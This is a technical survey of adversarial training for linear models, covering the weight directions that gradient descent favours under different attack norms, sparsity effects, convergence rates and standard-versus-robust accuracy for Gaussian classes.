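Feng and Paudice's dataset has two examples, $(1/2, 1/4)$ and $(1/2, 1/2)$, both labelled $+1$. The classifier has no intercept, and each attacker has a radius of 1/4. Among weight vectors with $\ell_2$ norm 1, gradient descent approaches the one whose smallest robust margin is largest.

We can find this direction geometrically, without any training. We first form the convex hull of the positions to which the attacker can move the examples, which is the smallest convex set containing them all. Any example labelled $-1$ would first have to be multiplied by $-1$. The favoured direction points from the origin to $z^*$, the point of the hull nearest the origin. For any unit vector $w$, the lowest score in the hull is at most $w\cdot z^*$, which is at most $\|z^*\|_2$. The unit vector pointing towards $z^*$ reaches this limit. If some point in the hull had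 a lower score than $z^*$ under this vector, moving slightly from $z^*$ towards that point would bring us closer to the origin, contradicting the choice of $z^*$ as the nearest point.

Without an attacker, the hull is the vertical line segment between the two examples. Its nearest point to the origin is $(1/2, 1/4)$, so the direction is $(2,1)/\sqrt5$, or about $(0.894, 0.447)$.

An $\ell_2$ attacker thickens the segment by 1/4 on all sides. The point nearest the origin moves 1/4 closer to it, and its direction from the origin stays the same.

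An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can move each example anywhere within a square with sides of 1/2. The two squares together fill a rectangle, from 1/4 to 3/4 in the first feature and from 0 to 3/4 in the second. The rectangle's nearest point to the origin is the corner $(1/4, 0)$, so the weights point in the direction $(1, 0)$.

An $\ell_1$ attacker can move each example anywhere within a diamond. The diamond around $(1/2, 1/4)$ has a left corner at $(1/4, 1/4)$ and a bottom corner at $(1/2, 0)$. The edge between them lies on the line where the two features sum to 1/2, and the left corner is the point on that line nearest the origin. The weight direction is therefore $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, or about $(0.707, 0.707)$.

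The table gives the smallest robust margin of each direction under each attack.

| Direction | No attack | $\ell_2$ attack | $\ell_\infty$ attack | $\ell_1$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.894, 0.447)$ | 0.559 | 0.309 | 0.224 | 0.335 |
| $(1, 0)$ | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| $(0.707, 0.707)$ | 0.530 | 0.280 | 0.177 | 0.354 |

The weight direction changes gradually with the radius. At an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1, the nearest point is $(0.4, 0.15)$ and the direction is about $(0.936, 0.351)$. The second weight reaches zero at a radius of 1/4 and stays there until 1/2, where the data stop being robustly separable. Under $\ell_1$ attacks, the direction turns the other way, to about $(0.848, 0.530)$ at a radius of 0.1. It reaches $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ at 1/4 and stays there until the data stop being robustly separable at 3/4.

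### What happens with more features

With a single training example, the nearest point is that example after the attacker has moved it as close to the origin as possible. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker moves every feature towards zero by $\varepsilon$, stopping at zero if it gets there. Lasso shrinks a weight by the same rule in the simplest case. An $\ell_1$ attacker lowers the largest features to a common level, with a total reduction of $\varepsilon$. An $\ell_2$ attacker scales the whole example down. The weights grow in proportion to the resulting point, shown here for the example $(0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2)$ and a radius of 0.3.

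| Attack norm | Favoured weights, up to scale |
|---|---|
| no attack | $(0.9,\ 0.8,\ 0.3,\ 0.2)$ |
| $\ell_\infty$ | $(0.6,\ 0.5,\ 0,\ 0)$ |
| $\ell_2$ | $(0.69,\ 0.61,\ 0.23,\ 0.15)$ |
| $\ell_1$ | $(0.7,\ 0.7,\ 0.3,\ 0.2)$ |

With more than one example, the same rules apply to a weighted average of the vectors $y_ix_i$ instead of a single example. This average includes only the examples with the smallest robust margin, and the attack norm can change which examples these are. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, a feature gets zero weight if the absolute value of its average is at most the attack radius.

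Attack norms strictly between $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ do not produce exact zeros. Like the ridge penalty, their dual norms have zero slope in any weight that is zero, so they do not keep the weight at zero if the average of its feature is nonzero. On the two-point dataset, an $\ell_4$ attack of radius 1/4 gives a weight direction of about $(0.95, 0.31)$. The second weight is smaller than in ordinary training but not zero.

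The choice of norm doesn't always matter. Li and colleagues ran experiments on four points, $(-0.5, 1)$ and $(2, 1)$ labelled $+1$, and $(-0.5,-1)$ and $(-0.75,-1)$ labelled $-1$. Ordinary training favours the direction $(0, 1)$, because the first feature has the opposite sign to the label for one example and the same sign for the others. Under any of the three norms, an attack of radius 0.5 can move the hull's closest point to the origin only as far as $(0, 0.5)$, so adversarial training favours the same direction.

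### Why gradient descent finds this direction

Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest $\ell_2$ robust margin, provided the data are robustly separable and the steps are small enough. Intuitively, each step adds a positive combination of perturbed examples to the weights, so if training starts at zero, the weights are always a multiple of some point in the convex hull of those examples. As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest robust margins have nearly all the influence under the exponential loss.

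Suppose the direction settles down. The weights are then proportional to a point $z^*$, which is an average of perturbed examples that all have the lowest score in the hull. Averaging their scores gives

$$z^*\cdot z^* = \min_{z}\; z^*\cdot z ,$$

where the minimum is over the hull. This is exactly the condition for $z^*$ to be the nearest point to the origin. (The harder part of the proof is showing that the direction really does settle.)

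The result brings in two norms. The attacker contributes the dual norm, and gradient descent contributes the $\ell_2$ norm, which other optimisers can replace with a different one. Li and colleagues show that training in effect maximises the ordinary margin relative to a mixture of the two. We can work out the proportions of this mixture directly. Let $m(w)$ be the smallest ordinary margin in the dataset and let $\gamma$ be the largest robust margin that any $w$ with $\|w\|_2=1$ can achieve. Scaling $w$ up or down scales every term equally, so for all weights

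$$m(w)-\varepsilon\|w\|_p\le\gamma\|w\|_2, \qquad\text{or}\qquad m(w)\le\gamma\|w\|_2+\varepsilon\|w\|_p ,$$

with equality only in the favoured direction. That direction therefore maximises $m(w)$ divided by $\gamma\|w\|_2+\varepsilon\|w\|_p$. The dual norm counts $\varepsilon/\gamma$ times as much as the $\ell_2$ norm, and this ratio rises with the radius both because $\varepsilon$ grows and because $\gamma$ shrinks. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks on the two-point dataset, the numbers are as follows.

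| $\ell_\infty$ radius | Direction | Robust margin $\gamma$ | Ratio $\varepsilon/\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(0.894, 0.447)$ | 0.559 | 0 |
| 0.1 | $(0.936, 0.351)$ | 0.427 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | $(0.986, 0.164)$ | 0.304 | 0.66 |
| 0.25 | $(1, 0)$ | 0.250 | 1 |
| 0.4 | $(1, 0)$ | 0.100 | 4 |
| 0.49 | $(1, 0)$ | 0.010 | 49 |

As the radius approaches the largest value at which the data are robustly separable, $\gamma$ falls to zero and the ratio grows without limit. The dual norm then almost entirely determines the direction, and training approaches the classifier that maximises $m(w)/\|w\|_p$. This classifier withstands the largest attack in the chosen norm.

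When several weight vectors are equally robust, gradient descent still converges to the one with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm. Suppose the only example is $(1, 1)$ and the attack is $\ell_\infty$. All nonnegative weight vectors with the same sum, such as $(1, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$, withstand the same attack radius. Equal weights have the smallest $\ell_2$ norm, so gradient descent gives both features the same weight. So $\ell_\infty$ attacks don't make the classifier drop one of two identical features, even though they favour sparse weights in general.

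### Why $\ell_2$ attacks change only the speed

For an $\ell_2$ attack, the dual norm is also $\ell_2$. Every weight vector with an $\ell_2$ norm of 1 therefore has a smallest robust margin of

$$m(w)-\varepsilon\|w\|_2=m(w)-\varepsilon .$$

Subtracting the same constant from every candidate does not change which one is best, so at every radius for which the data are robustly separable, adversarial training favours the same direction as ordinary training.

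However, the attack can make gradient descent reach this direction much faster. Let $\gamma_2$ be the largest ordinary margin for weights with an $\ell_2$ norm of 1. After $t$ steps of ordinary training, the loss is roughly $1/t$, which requires a weight norm of about $(\ln t)/\gamma_2$. Under attack, the robust margin grows by only $\gamma_2-\varepsilon$ per unit of weight norm, so the same loss requires a norm of about $(\ln t)/(\gamma_2-\varepsilon)$. When $\varepsilon = 0.95\,\gamma_2$, this norm is 20 times as large as in ordinary training. Li and colleagues show, under a condition on the examples nearest the boundary, that the part of the weight vector perpendicular to the favoured direction stays bounded, so longer weights point closer to that direction.

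If the radius is set closer to $\gamma_2$ as the planned number of steps $T$ increases, the error in the weights' direction shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, compared with $1/\ln T$ for ordinary training. This speed-up requires a radius just below $\gamma_2$, which depends on the data and which a practitioner wouldn't normally know in advance. In the experiment on the four points, with a radius of $0.95\,\gamma_2$, the loss on unaltered examples also fell much faster than in ordinary training.

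*Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* by Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019) reaches a similar conclusion. With $\ell_2$ attacks of radius $\varepsilon$, gradient descent obtains a margin of $\varepsilon$ in a number of steps at most polynomial in $1/(\gamma_2-\varepsilon)$, while ordinary training may need exponentially many. Adversarial examples alone aren't enough to produce this speed-up. Charles and colleagues also consider a learner that keeps all earlier adversarial examples and, in each round, picks any classifier that labels them correctly. In the worst case, this learner needs exponentially many rounds in the number of features.

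### Larger steps, and a very slow approach to zero

According to Feng and Paudice, the convergence theorem of Li and colleagues needs a step size that shrinks exponentially with the square root of the number of features. Nobody trains with steps that small. Feng and Paudice prove that under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the same direction with any constant step size. They also improve the bound on the error in the direction after $t$ steps from $1/\sqrt{\ln t}$ to

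$$\frac{\ln\ln t}{\ln t},$$

up to a constant factor, and use the two-point dataset to show that no better general rate is possible.

At a radius of 1/4, both weights are positive after the first step. The attacker then moves the examples to $(1/4, 0)$ and $(1/4, 1/4)$, with robust margins of $w_1/4$ and $(w_1+w_2)/4$. Both examples raise $w_1$, which grows like $4\ln t$. Only the second example raises $w_2$, and its influence fades faster because its margin is larger, so $w_2$ grows like $4\ln\ln t$.

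So the second weight never returns to zero, even though the limiting direction is $(1, 0)$. Instead, its share of the total keeps shrinking. The ratio $(\ln\ln t)/\ln t$ is still 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion.

A radius of 1/4 is the smallest at which the limiting direction is $(1, 0)$. A larger radius helps, but the second weight still doesn't vanish. At a radius of 0.3, the attacker moves the examples to $(0.2, -0.05)$ and $(0.2, 0.2)$. They now pull $w_2$ in opposite directions, and the pulls balance when the second example has a quarter of the first one's influence, which happens at $w_2=4\ln 4\approx5.5$. The second weight settles there while the first keeps growing. Getting a sparse classifier from such a run would require setting small weights to zero afterwards.

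The loss can also fall very slowly. For any number of steps $T$ above $64/\varepsilon$ and any radius below 2, Feng and Paudice construct a dataset on which the adversarial loss after $T$ steps is still above a positive constant that depends only on the radius, whatever the step size. The dataset has a single example, with one feature equal to 2 and $16T^4$ features equal to $1/(4T^2)$. An $\ell_\infty$ attack can cancel all the small features, so the best direction uses only the large one.

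Gradient descent gives each small feature some weight on its first step. After that, the penalty pushes the weight back across zero, and the weight keeps jumping from one side to the other. Each jump is small, but there are so many small features that the combined penalty on their weights outweighs the progress on the large feature. Smaller steps reduce the jumps but make progress on the large feature too slow.

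This result describes the worst case. For $T=100$, the example has 1.6 billion small features. The constant can also be tiny. In the proof for smaller step sizes, it is $\ln(1+\varepsilon/192)$, or about 0.005 at a radius of 1. On any fixed robustly separable dataset, the loss goes to zero roughly like $1/t$, although it may rise infinitely often along the way. In ordinary logistic regression, by contrast, the loss eventually falls at every step, and a suitably large step size can bring it down to about $1/T^2$ after $T$ steps.

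### Exact zeros when the data are not separable

When no classifier withstands every allowed perturbation, the weights stay finite and some of them can be exactly zero. Xie and Huo (2025), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation*, work out how often this happens. They assume a generalised linear model, such as linear, logistic or Poisson regression, in which the expected response depends on the inputs only through $w^*\cdot x$ for some true weight vector $w^*$. They keep the number of features fixed while the number of examples $n$ grows and the radius shrinks.

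For a small attack radius $\varepsilon$, the adversarial loss is close to the ordinary loss plus $\varepsilon r\|w\|_1$, where $r$ is the average steepness of the loss at the true weights. If a weight's true value is zero, random variation in the sample gives the ordinary loss a slope of about $1/\sqrt n$ in that weight. The $\ell_1$ penalty rises with slope $\varepsilon r$ on either side of zero, which keeps the estimate at exactly zero if $\varepsilon r$ is the larger slope. If $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/\sqrt n$, the estimate is nearly always nonzero and the attack makes no difference in large samples. If $\varepsilon=c/\sqrt n$ for a constant $c$, the two slopes are of similar size, so the estimate is exactly zero with positive probability.

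We can calculate the probability of an exact zero in the simplest case, where the features are independent standard normal variables and the response is linear with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. When both are multiplied by $\sqrt n$, the random pull is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the resistance is $c\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.80\,c\sigma$. Both are proportional to $\sigma$, so in the limit the probability depends only on $c$.

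| Constant $c$ | Probability that a truly zero weight comes out as zero | Bias of each nonzero weight towards zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | $0.80\,\sigma/\sqrt n$ |
| 2 | 89% | $1.60\,\sigma/\sqrt n$ |
| 3 | 98% | $2.39\,\sigma/\sqrt n$ |

The random error in each nonzero weight has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt n$. At $c=3$, the model correctly sets nearly all the zero weights to zero, but the bias in the other weights is more than twice this standard deviation.

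With independent features, a radius that shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$ sets a truly zero weight to exactly zero with a probability that approaches 1, because the resistance eventually becomes much stronger than the random pull. Xie and Huo conclude that only radii of order $1/\sqrt n$ can produce exact zeros, which is right to exclude smaller radii but too strong in excluding larger ones. A larger radius also gives the nonzero weights a bias of order $\varepsilon$, which is larger than their random error. With correlated features, this bias can push other weights away from zero, so whether the truly zero weights are set to exactly zero depends on the correlations.

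The analysis also covers attack norms strictly between $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$. These attacks bias the estimates but produce no exact zeros, as on separable data.

### A separate limit for each feature

A single radius has to be large enough to remove the useless features and small enough not to distort the useful ones. To avoid this conflict, Xie and Huo propose a two-step method, which they call adaptive adversarial training. The first step is ordinary training, which gives weights $\hat w$. The second step is adversarial training in which the attacker can change feature $j$ by at most $\varepsilon/|\hat w_j|$. The dual norm becomes

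$$\sum_j \frac{|w_j|}{|\hat w_j|} ,$$

so the penalty is strong for features that had small weights in the first step and weak for the others. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, for example, the attacker can change a feature with a first-step weight of 2 by 0.05, and one with a first-step weight of 0.05 by 2.

If a weight's true value is zero, its first-step estimate is usually about $1/\sqrt n$ in size, so the penalty on it is about $\varepsilon\sqrt n$. This exceeds the random noise of about $1/\sqrt n$ if $\varepsilon$ is much larger than $1/n$. The bias in the nonzero weights is negligible if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/\sqrt n$. Any radius of order $n^{-a}$ with $a$ between 1/2 and 1 meets both conditions. Xie and Huo prove that the method then finds the right set of nonzero weights with probability approaching 1, and that it estimates them without bias in the limit.

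The method was tested on simulated data with ten features. Three of the true weights were nonzero in the linear regression, and two were nonzero in the logistic regression. The table gives the $\ell_2$ distance between the estimated and true weights.

| Method | Radius | Linear, $n=100$ | Linear, $n=1{,}000$ | Logistic, $n=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ attack | $n^{-1/3}$ | 0.567 | 0.242 | 0.092 |
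| $\ell_\infty$ attack | $n^{-1/2}$ | 0.241 | 0.050 | 0.032 |
| $\ell_\infty$ attack | $n^{-1}$ | 0.090 | 0.030 | 0.082 |
| adaptive attack | $n^{-2/3}$ | 0.161 | 0.025 | 0.014 |

The adaptive attack had the lowest error in the larger samples, but with 100 examples the plain attack with the smallest radius did better. That plain attack did not effectively shrink the weights whose true value was zero, so a model with low overall error may not be sparse. The adaptive attack is less useful for describing a real threat, because a real attacker has no reason to respect limits that depend on an earlier fit.

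### Sparse matrices and sparse components

The same effect can produce sparse estimates of things other than a classifier's weights. Xie (2026), in *Adversarially Perturbed Precision Matrix Estimation*, applies it to the inverse of a covariance matrix. For normally distributed data, a zero off the diagonal of this matrix means that two variables are independent once we know all the others. The usual loss for an estimate $C$ is

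$$-\log\det C+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_i^\top C\,x_i ,$$

and the attacker changes each $x_i$ within a fixed radius to make the loss larger.

This loss is quadratic in the perturbation, so the dual norm no longer gives the exact answer. Finding the worst $\ell_\infty$ perturbation is NP-hard, so Xie minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss. This bound is the ordinary loss plus a weighted sum of the absolute values of the entries of $C$. With a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$, entries whose true value is zero are estimated as exactly zero with positive probability, as in regression. For an $\ell_2$ attack, no such bound is necessary, and the result is an existing method that shrinks the eigenvalues of the matrix instead of setting individual entries to zero.

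The weights in the upper bound are larger for variables with larger typical values. This helps when the variables have very different scales. In one simulation with 40 samples and 30 variables, five of them scaled up tenfold, the $\ell_\infty$ method left 99.4% of the true zeros at zero, compared with 78.1% for the standard method with a uniform $\ell_1$ penalty. But it found only 11.5% of the nonzero entries, while the standard method found 23.2%. On standardised data, the standard method left 99.3% of the true zeros at zero and found 9.6% of the nonzero entries, so much of the difference came from the scaling.

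Vävinggren, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, use an attacker only to set weights to zero. Principal component analysis summarises data with a few weighted combinations of the features, and these combinations normally give some weight to every feature. The attacker can change the value of each combination by up to $\varepsilon$ times the $\ell_1$ norm of its weights. For fixed reconstruction directions, the problem splits into a separate linear regression under $\ell_\infty$ attacks for each combination. The responses in each regression are the values given by that combination's reconstruction direction. Because the problem takes this form, the method can set weights to exactly zero.

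## How does the attack norm change accuracy on new data?

The attack norm determines the direction of the weights, and a linear classifier's accuracy on new data depends on how close that direction is to the one that separates the classes. For data from two Gaussian classes, theorists can calculate this accuracy exactly. In the simplest case, $\ell_2$ attacks leave standard accuracy unchanged or raise it. Attacks in the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms can also lower it, because they push the weights towards patterns that may not match the data.

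### Two Gaussian classes

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi study two classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$. An example with label $y$ is $y\mu$ plus independent standard normal noise in each feature. The margin of a new example is then normal with mean $w\cdot\mu$ and standard deviation $\|w\|_2$, and the worst perturbation lowers it by $\varepsilon\|w\|_p$. So

$$\text{standard accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\|w\|_2}\right),\qquad \text{robust accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu-\varepsilon\|w\|_p}{\|w\|_2}\right),$$

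where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. The first ratio equals $a\|\mu\|_2$, where $a$ is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $\mu$. I.e. standard accuracy depends only on this alignment and on how far apart the classes are. If $\|\mu\|_2=1$, no classifier can do better than $\Phi(1)=84.1\%$.

The hard part is predicting which weights training will produce. To do this, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi let the number of examples $n$ and the number of features $d$ grow together at a fixed ratio $n/d$. In this limit, the alignment, the $\ell_2$ norm and the dual norm of the weights converge to fixed values that solve an optimisation problem with a few scalar variables. Their main tool is the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, which lets them replace the $n\times d$ matrix of random inputs with two random vectors, one with $n$ entries and one with $d$.

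Simulations with 400 features, averaged over 100 trials per point, matched the predictions almost perfectly. The entries of $\mu$ were random normal numbers with variance $1/d$, which makes $\|\mu\|_2$ about 1. The numerical examples below use that length unless stated otherwise.

### How many examples can a robust classifier fit?

With few examples per feature, some classifier can nearly always label the whole training set correctly under attack. Above a threshold value of $n/d$, almost certainly none can. For $\ell_2$ attacks and $\|\mu\|_2=1$, the threshold is

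$$\max_{0\le a<1}\ \frac{1-a^2}{\mathbb E\big[(\varepsilon-a+g)_+^2\big]},$$

where $g$ is a standard normal variable, $\mathbb E$ is the average over $g$, and $(t)_+$ means $\max(t,0)$. Suppose the weights have length 1 and alignment $a$. The signal contributes $a$ to each margin, and the example falls short of the required $\varepsilon$ by $(\varepsilon-a+g)_+$. The part of the weights perpendicular to $\mu$, with squared length $1-a^2$, has to make up these shortfalls by fitting the noise.

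The threshold is about 3.7 examples per feature without an attack, 2.3 at a radius of 0.25, 1.5 at 0.5 and 0.7 at 1.

For other attack norms, the dual norm sets the threshold. Robust separability means that some weight vector with $\|w\|_p\le1/\varepsilon$ gives every example a margin above 1, so a larger radius leaves a smaller set of weights to choose from. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi measure the relevant part of this set by its spherical width, which is how far the set extends in a random direction on average. A narrower set can fit less noise, so the threshold falls. (Their general formula for the threshold prints a minimum where their worked examples correctly take a maximum.)

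### Attacks in the $\ell_2$ norm: flat, then rising

As long as the data are robustly separable, $\ell_2$ attacks don't change the direction that gradient descent approaches, so they don't change standard accuracy. With one example per feature, this holds up to an attack radius of about 0.77.

| $\ell_2$ radius, with $n=d$ | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 70% | 61% |
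| 0.5 | 70% | 51% |
| 0.75 | 70% | 41% |
| just below 1.41 | 76% | 24% |

At a radius of 0.75, the classifier withstands every attack on the training set but fewer than half of those on new examples.

Once the data stop being robustly separable, standard accuracy rises with the radius. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi saw this at every ratio $n/d$ they tried. The explanation starts from the earlier test for whether zero weights are optimal. With $\bar z$ again the average of $y_ix_i$, any weights $w$ that beat zero weights must satisfy

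$$w\cdot\bar z>\varepsilon\|w\|_p .$$

For an $\ell_2$ attack, the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $\bar z$ therefore exceeds $\varepsilon/\|\bar z\|_2$. As $\varepsilon$ approaches $\|\bar z\|_2$, where the weights become zero, the direction of $w$ must approach that of $\bar z$. With equal noise in every feature, $\bar z$ is the natural estimate of $\mu$. Its alignment with $\mu$ is $1/\sqrt{1+d/n}$, which gives the 76% in the table.

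A strong $\ell_2$ attack makes the classifier average the examples instead of concentrating on the difficult ones. This differs from linear regression, where Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found earlier that standard accuracy first improves and then gets worse as the attack radius grows.

### Attacks in the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ norms: down, up and down again

Under $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks, standard accuracy falls as the radius grows, as long as the data remain robustly separable. It then rises to a peak and falls again. The radius at which it peaks depends on $n/d$.

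The falls in accuracy make sense because the simulations generate $\mu$ so that every feature carries some signal, but in different amounts. An $\ell_\infty$ attack favours weights of zero, which discards signal, and an $\ell_1$ attack evens out the largest weights, so they no longer reflect the differences in signal. The rise in the middle probably occurs because the classifier relies less on a few difficult examples and more on the average, as it does under $\ell_2$ attacks.

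The inequality above also shows which weights each attack produces just before the weights become zero. An $\ell_1$ attack produces weights of equal size with the signs of $\bar z$. With $n=d$, these have a standard accuracy of 71%, slightly better than ordinary training. An $\ell_\infty$ attack leaves a single nonzero weight, on the feature where $\bar z$ is largest in absolute value. With 400 features, that classifier has a standard accuracy of only about 54%.

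A different $\mu$ can reverse the conclusion about $\ell_\infty$ attacks. This is easiest to see for a simplified learner that picks the weights of length 1 with the highest average robust margin. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, this learner moves every entry of $\bar z$ towards zero by $\varepsilon$, stopping at zero, and scales the result to length 1. The table gives its standard accuracy for $n=d$ in the limit of many features.

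| $\ell_\infty$ radius | Signal spread over all features | Signal in one feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| $1/\sqrt d$ | 73.9% | 82.4% |
| $2/\sqrt d$ | 68.0% | 84.0% |
| $3/\sqrt d$ | 60.5% | 84.1% |

If all the signal is in one feature, the attack removes the noise from the other features and brings accuracy close to the 84.1% limit. The simplified learner in effect uses a linear loss, and Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi warn that accuracy can behave very differently with nonlinear losses. In particular, because it starts from the average, its curve for spread-out signal has no rise in the middle.

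### Which norms force a trade-off?

*Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) restates an earlier result by Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal on the best robust classifier when the class means are known. With equal noise in every feature, the best weights are $\mu-z$, where $z$ is the allowed perturbation nearest to $\mu$, and their robust accuracy is $\Phi(\|\mu-z\|_2)$.

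This rule also gave the favoured weights for a single training example, but here the class mean replaces the example. The results below use $\mu=(0.9,0.8,0.3,0.2)$ and a radius of 0.3.

| Attack | Best robust weights, up to scale | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy of weights $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | $(0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2)$ | 89.6% | 83.1% | 83.1% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | $(0.6, 0.5, 0, 0)$ | 88.6% | 78.3% | 76.8% |
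| $\ell_1$ | $(0.7, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2)$ | 89.5% | 85.4% | 85.1% |

Against $\ell_2$ attacks, the same weights are best for both kinds of accuracy, so there is no trade-off. With the other two norms there is a trade-off, although it is small here.

This depends on the noise being equal in every feature. With a general noise covariance $\Sigma$, the best weights without an attack are $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, while Dan and colleagues' formula for $\ell_2$ attacks gives $(\Sigma+cI)^{-1}\mu$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $c$ grows with the attack radius. The attack acts like extra noise of equal size in every direction, so it changes the weights most on features with little noise.

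$\ell_2$ attacks can also force a large trade-off between standard and robust accuracy. Suppose $\mu=(1,0.3)$, the noise variances are 1 and 0.01, and the attack radius is 0.3. The best standard classifier relies on the second feature and reaches 99.9% standard accuracy but only 62% robust accuracy. The best robust classifier reaches 82% robust accuracy, but its standard accuracy drops to about 95%.

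### How the amount of data changes the picture

*Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis, 2020) derives exact error formulas for $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks when training includes a ridge penalty. The paper evaluates the $\ell_\infty$ formulas for the hinge loss with a very weak ridge penalty. The training radius makes no visible difference to standard accuracy when there are very few examples per feature. Adversarial training improves standard accuracy when there are a moderate number of examples per feature and reduces it when there are many.

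In the first stage, examples are so scarce that every classifier is close to guessing and has little accuracy to lose. This explains the apparent conflict with the losses of accuracy that Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi report on separable data.

The last stage follows from the best robust weights. With unlimited data and weights of a given length, the average loss depends on the direction only through $w\cdot\mu-\varepsilon\|w\|_p$. The direction $\mu-z$ maximises this, so adversarial training finds the best robust classifier for its own radius. This isn't the best standard classifier for an $\ell_\infty$ attack, but it is for an $\ell_2$ attack at every radius below $\|\mu\|_2$. This agrees with a theorem of Taheri and colleagues, who show that with $\|\mu\|_2=1$, $\ell_2$ training at any radius from 0 to 1 approaches the best possible robust error as $n/d$ grows.

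In Taheri and colleagues' $\ell_\infty$ calculations, the best training radius was typically larger than the radius of the attacks at test time, and the gap grew as data became scarcer. The $\ell_2$ case suggests a reason. Robust accuracy at a test radius $\varepsilon'$ is then $\Phi(a\|\mu\|_2-\varepsilon')$, so the training radius that gives the highest alignment $a$ is the best choice against every test radius. In the example with $n=d$, a training radius just below 1.41 gives higher accuracy than ordinary training even on unaltered inputs.

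Neither group found double descent, the pattern in which test error rises near the point where a model can just fit its training data and then falls again. Taheri and colleagues note that the pattern does appear in adversarial linear regression under squared error.

### How fast can any method learn?

Adversarial training is only one way to use the data. Dan and colleagues ask how quickly any method can approach the best robust error. They define the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio, which for equal noise is $r=2\|\mu-z\|_2$, and show that the best achievable excess error is of order

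$$e^{-r^2/8}\,\frac dn ,$$

up to lower-order terms in the exponent. Here the excess error is the robust error above the best possible, for the hardest problem with a given $r$. The attack norm matters only through $r$.

The lower bound comes from an attack that shifts every example of one class by $-z$ and every example of the other by $z$, which moves the class means to $\pm(\mu-z)$. Robust classification is therefore at least as hard as ordinary classification with those means.

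For the upper bound, Dan and colleagues estimate the mean and covariance, find the point $z$ for those estimates, and substitute all three into the formula for the best weights. Their simulations compare this with an older method that uses $\bar z$ as the weights. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 0.1 with 50 features, the older method's excess error leveled off above zero because more data brought its weights closer to $\mu$ rather than $\mu-z$.

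Two problems that are equally easy without an attacker can have very different values of $r$. For example, with 10,000 features and an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.06, if every entry of $\mu$ is 0.06, then $\|\mu\|_2=6$ and the best standard error is about one in a billion. But the attacker can move both means to zero, and then no classifier can do better than guessing. If $\mu$ instead has a single entry of 6 and zeros elsewhere, the best standard error is the same, and the best robust error is also about one in a billion.

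Excess error can be substantially larger under attack than in ordinary classification, even when a good robust classifier exists. For an $\ell_2$ attack with equal noise, it is larger by a factor of about $e^{\varepsilon\|\mu\|_2-\varepsilon^2/2}$. (Dan and colleagues print the general expression for the logarithm of this factor with the wrong sign.) With $\|\mu\|_2=3$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the factor is about 12, so matching the ordinary excess error takes about 12 times as many examples.

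### Fitting wrong labels without much harm

All the results so far assume that the training labels are correct. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) allow a small fraction $\eta$ of them to be wrong. They also assume that the number of features $d$ is above roughly $n^2$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Adversarial training then fits every label, including the wrong ones. They prove that the test error can still come close to $\eta$, which is about the best possible when a fraction $\eta$ of the test labels is also wrong.

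Overfitting does little harm here because the examples are nearly perpendicular to each other. The classifier can memorise a mislabelled example by adding a little of that example's noise to the weights, which barely changes its scores on other examples. Chen and colleagues show that the losses on all training examples stay within a constant factor of each other, so no small group of mislabelled examples can dominate the gradient.

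After long training, their bound on the error is

$$\eta+\exp\!\left(-C_1\Big(\frac{\|\mu\|_2^2-4\varepsilon\|\mu\|_p}{(C_2+\varepsilon)\sqrt d}-\varepsilon s\Big)^{2}\right),$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. For the standard error, $s=0$. For the robust error, $s=1$ if the attack exponent $q$ is at most 2, and $s=d^{1/p-1/2}$ if it is larger. With 10,000 features, $s$ is 10 for an $\ell_4$ attack, and it approaches 100 as $q$ grows. So at the same radius, the bounds on robust and standard error move further apart for larger attack exponents.

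A gap between two upper bounds doesn't prove that the errors differ by that much, but the accuracy formulas for Gaussian noise and correct labels confirm the pattern. The attack subtracts $\varepsilon\|w\|_p/\|w\|_2$ inside $\Phi$, and for fixed weights this term never falls as $q$ rises. Much of the effect arises simply because a larger $q$ allows stronger attacks at the same radius.

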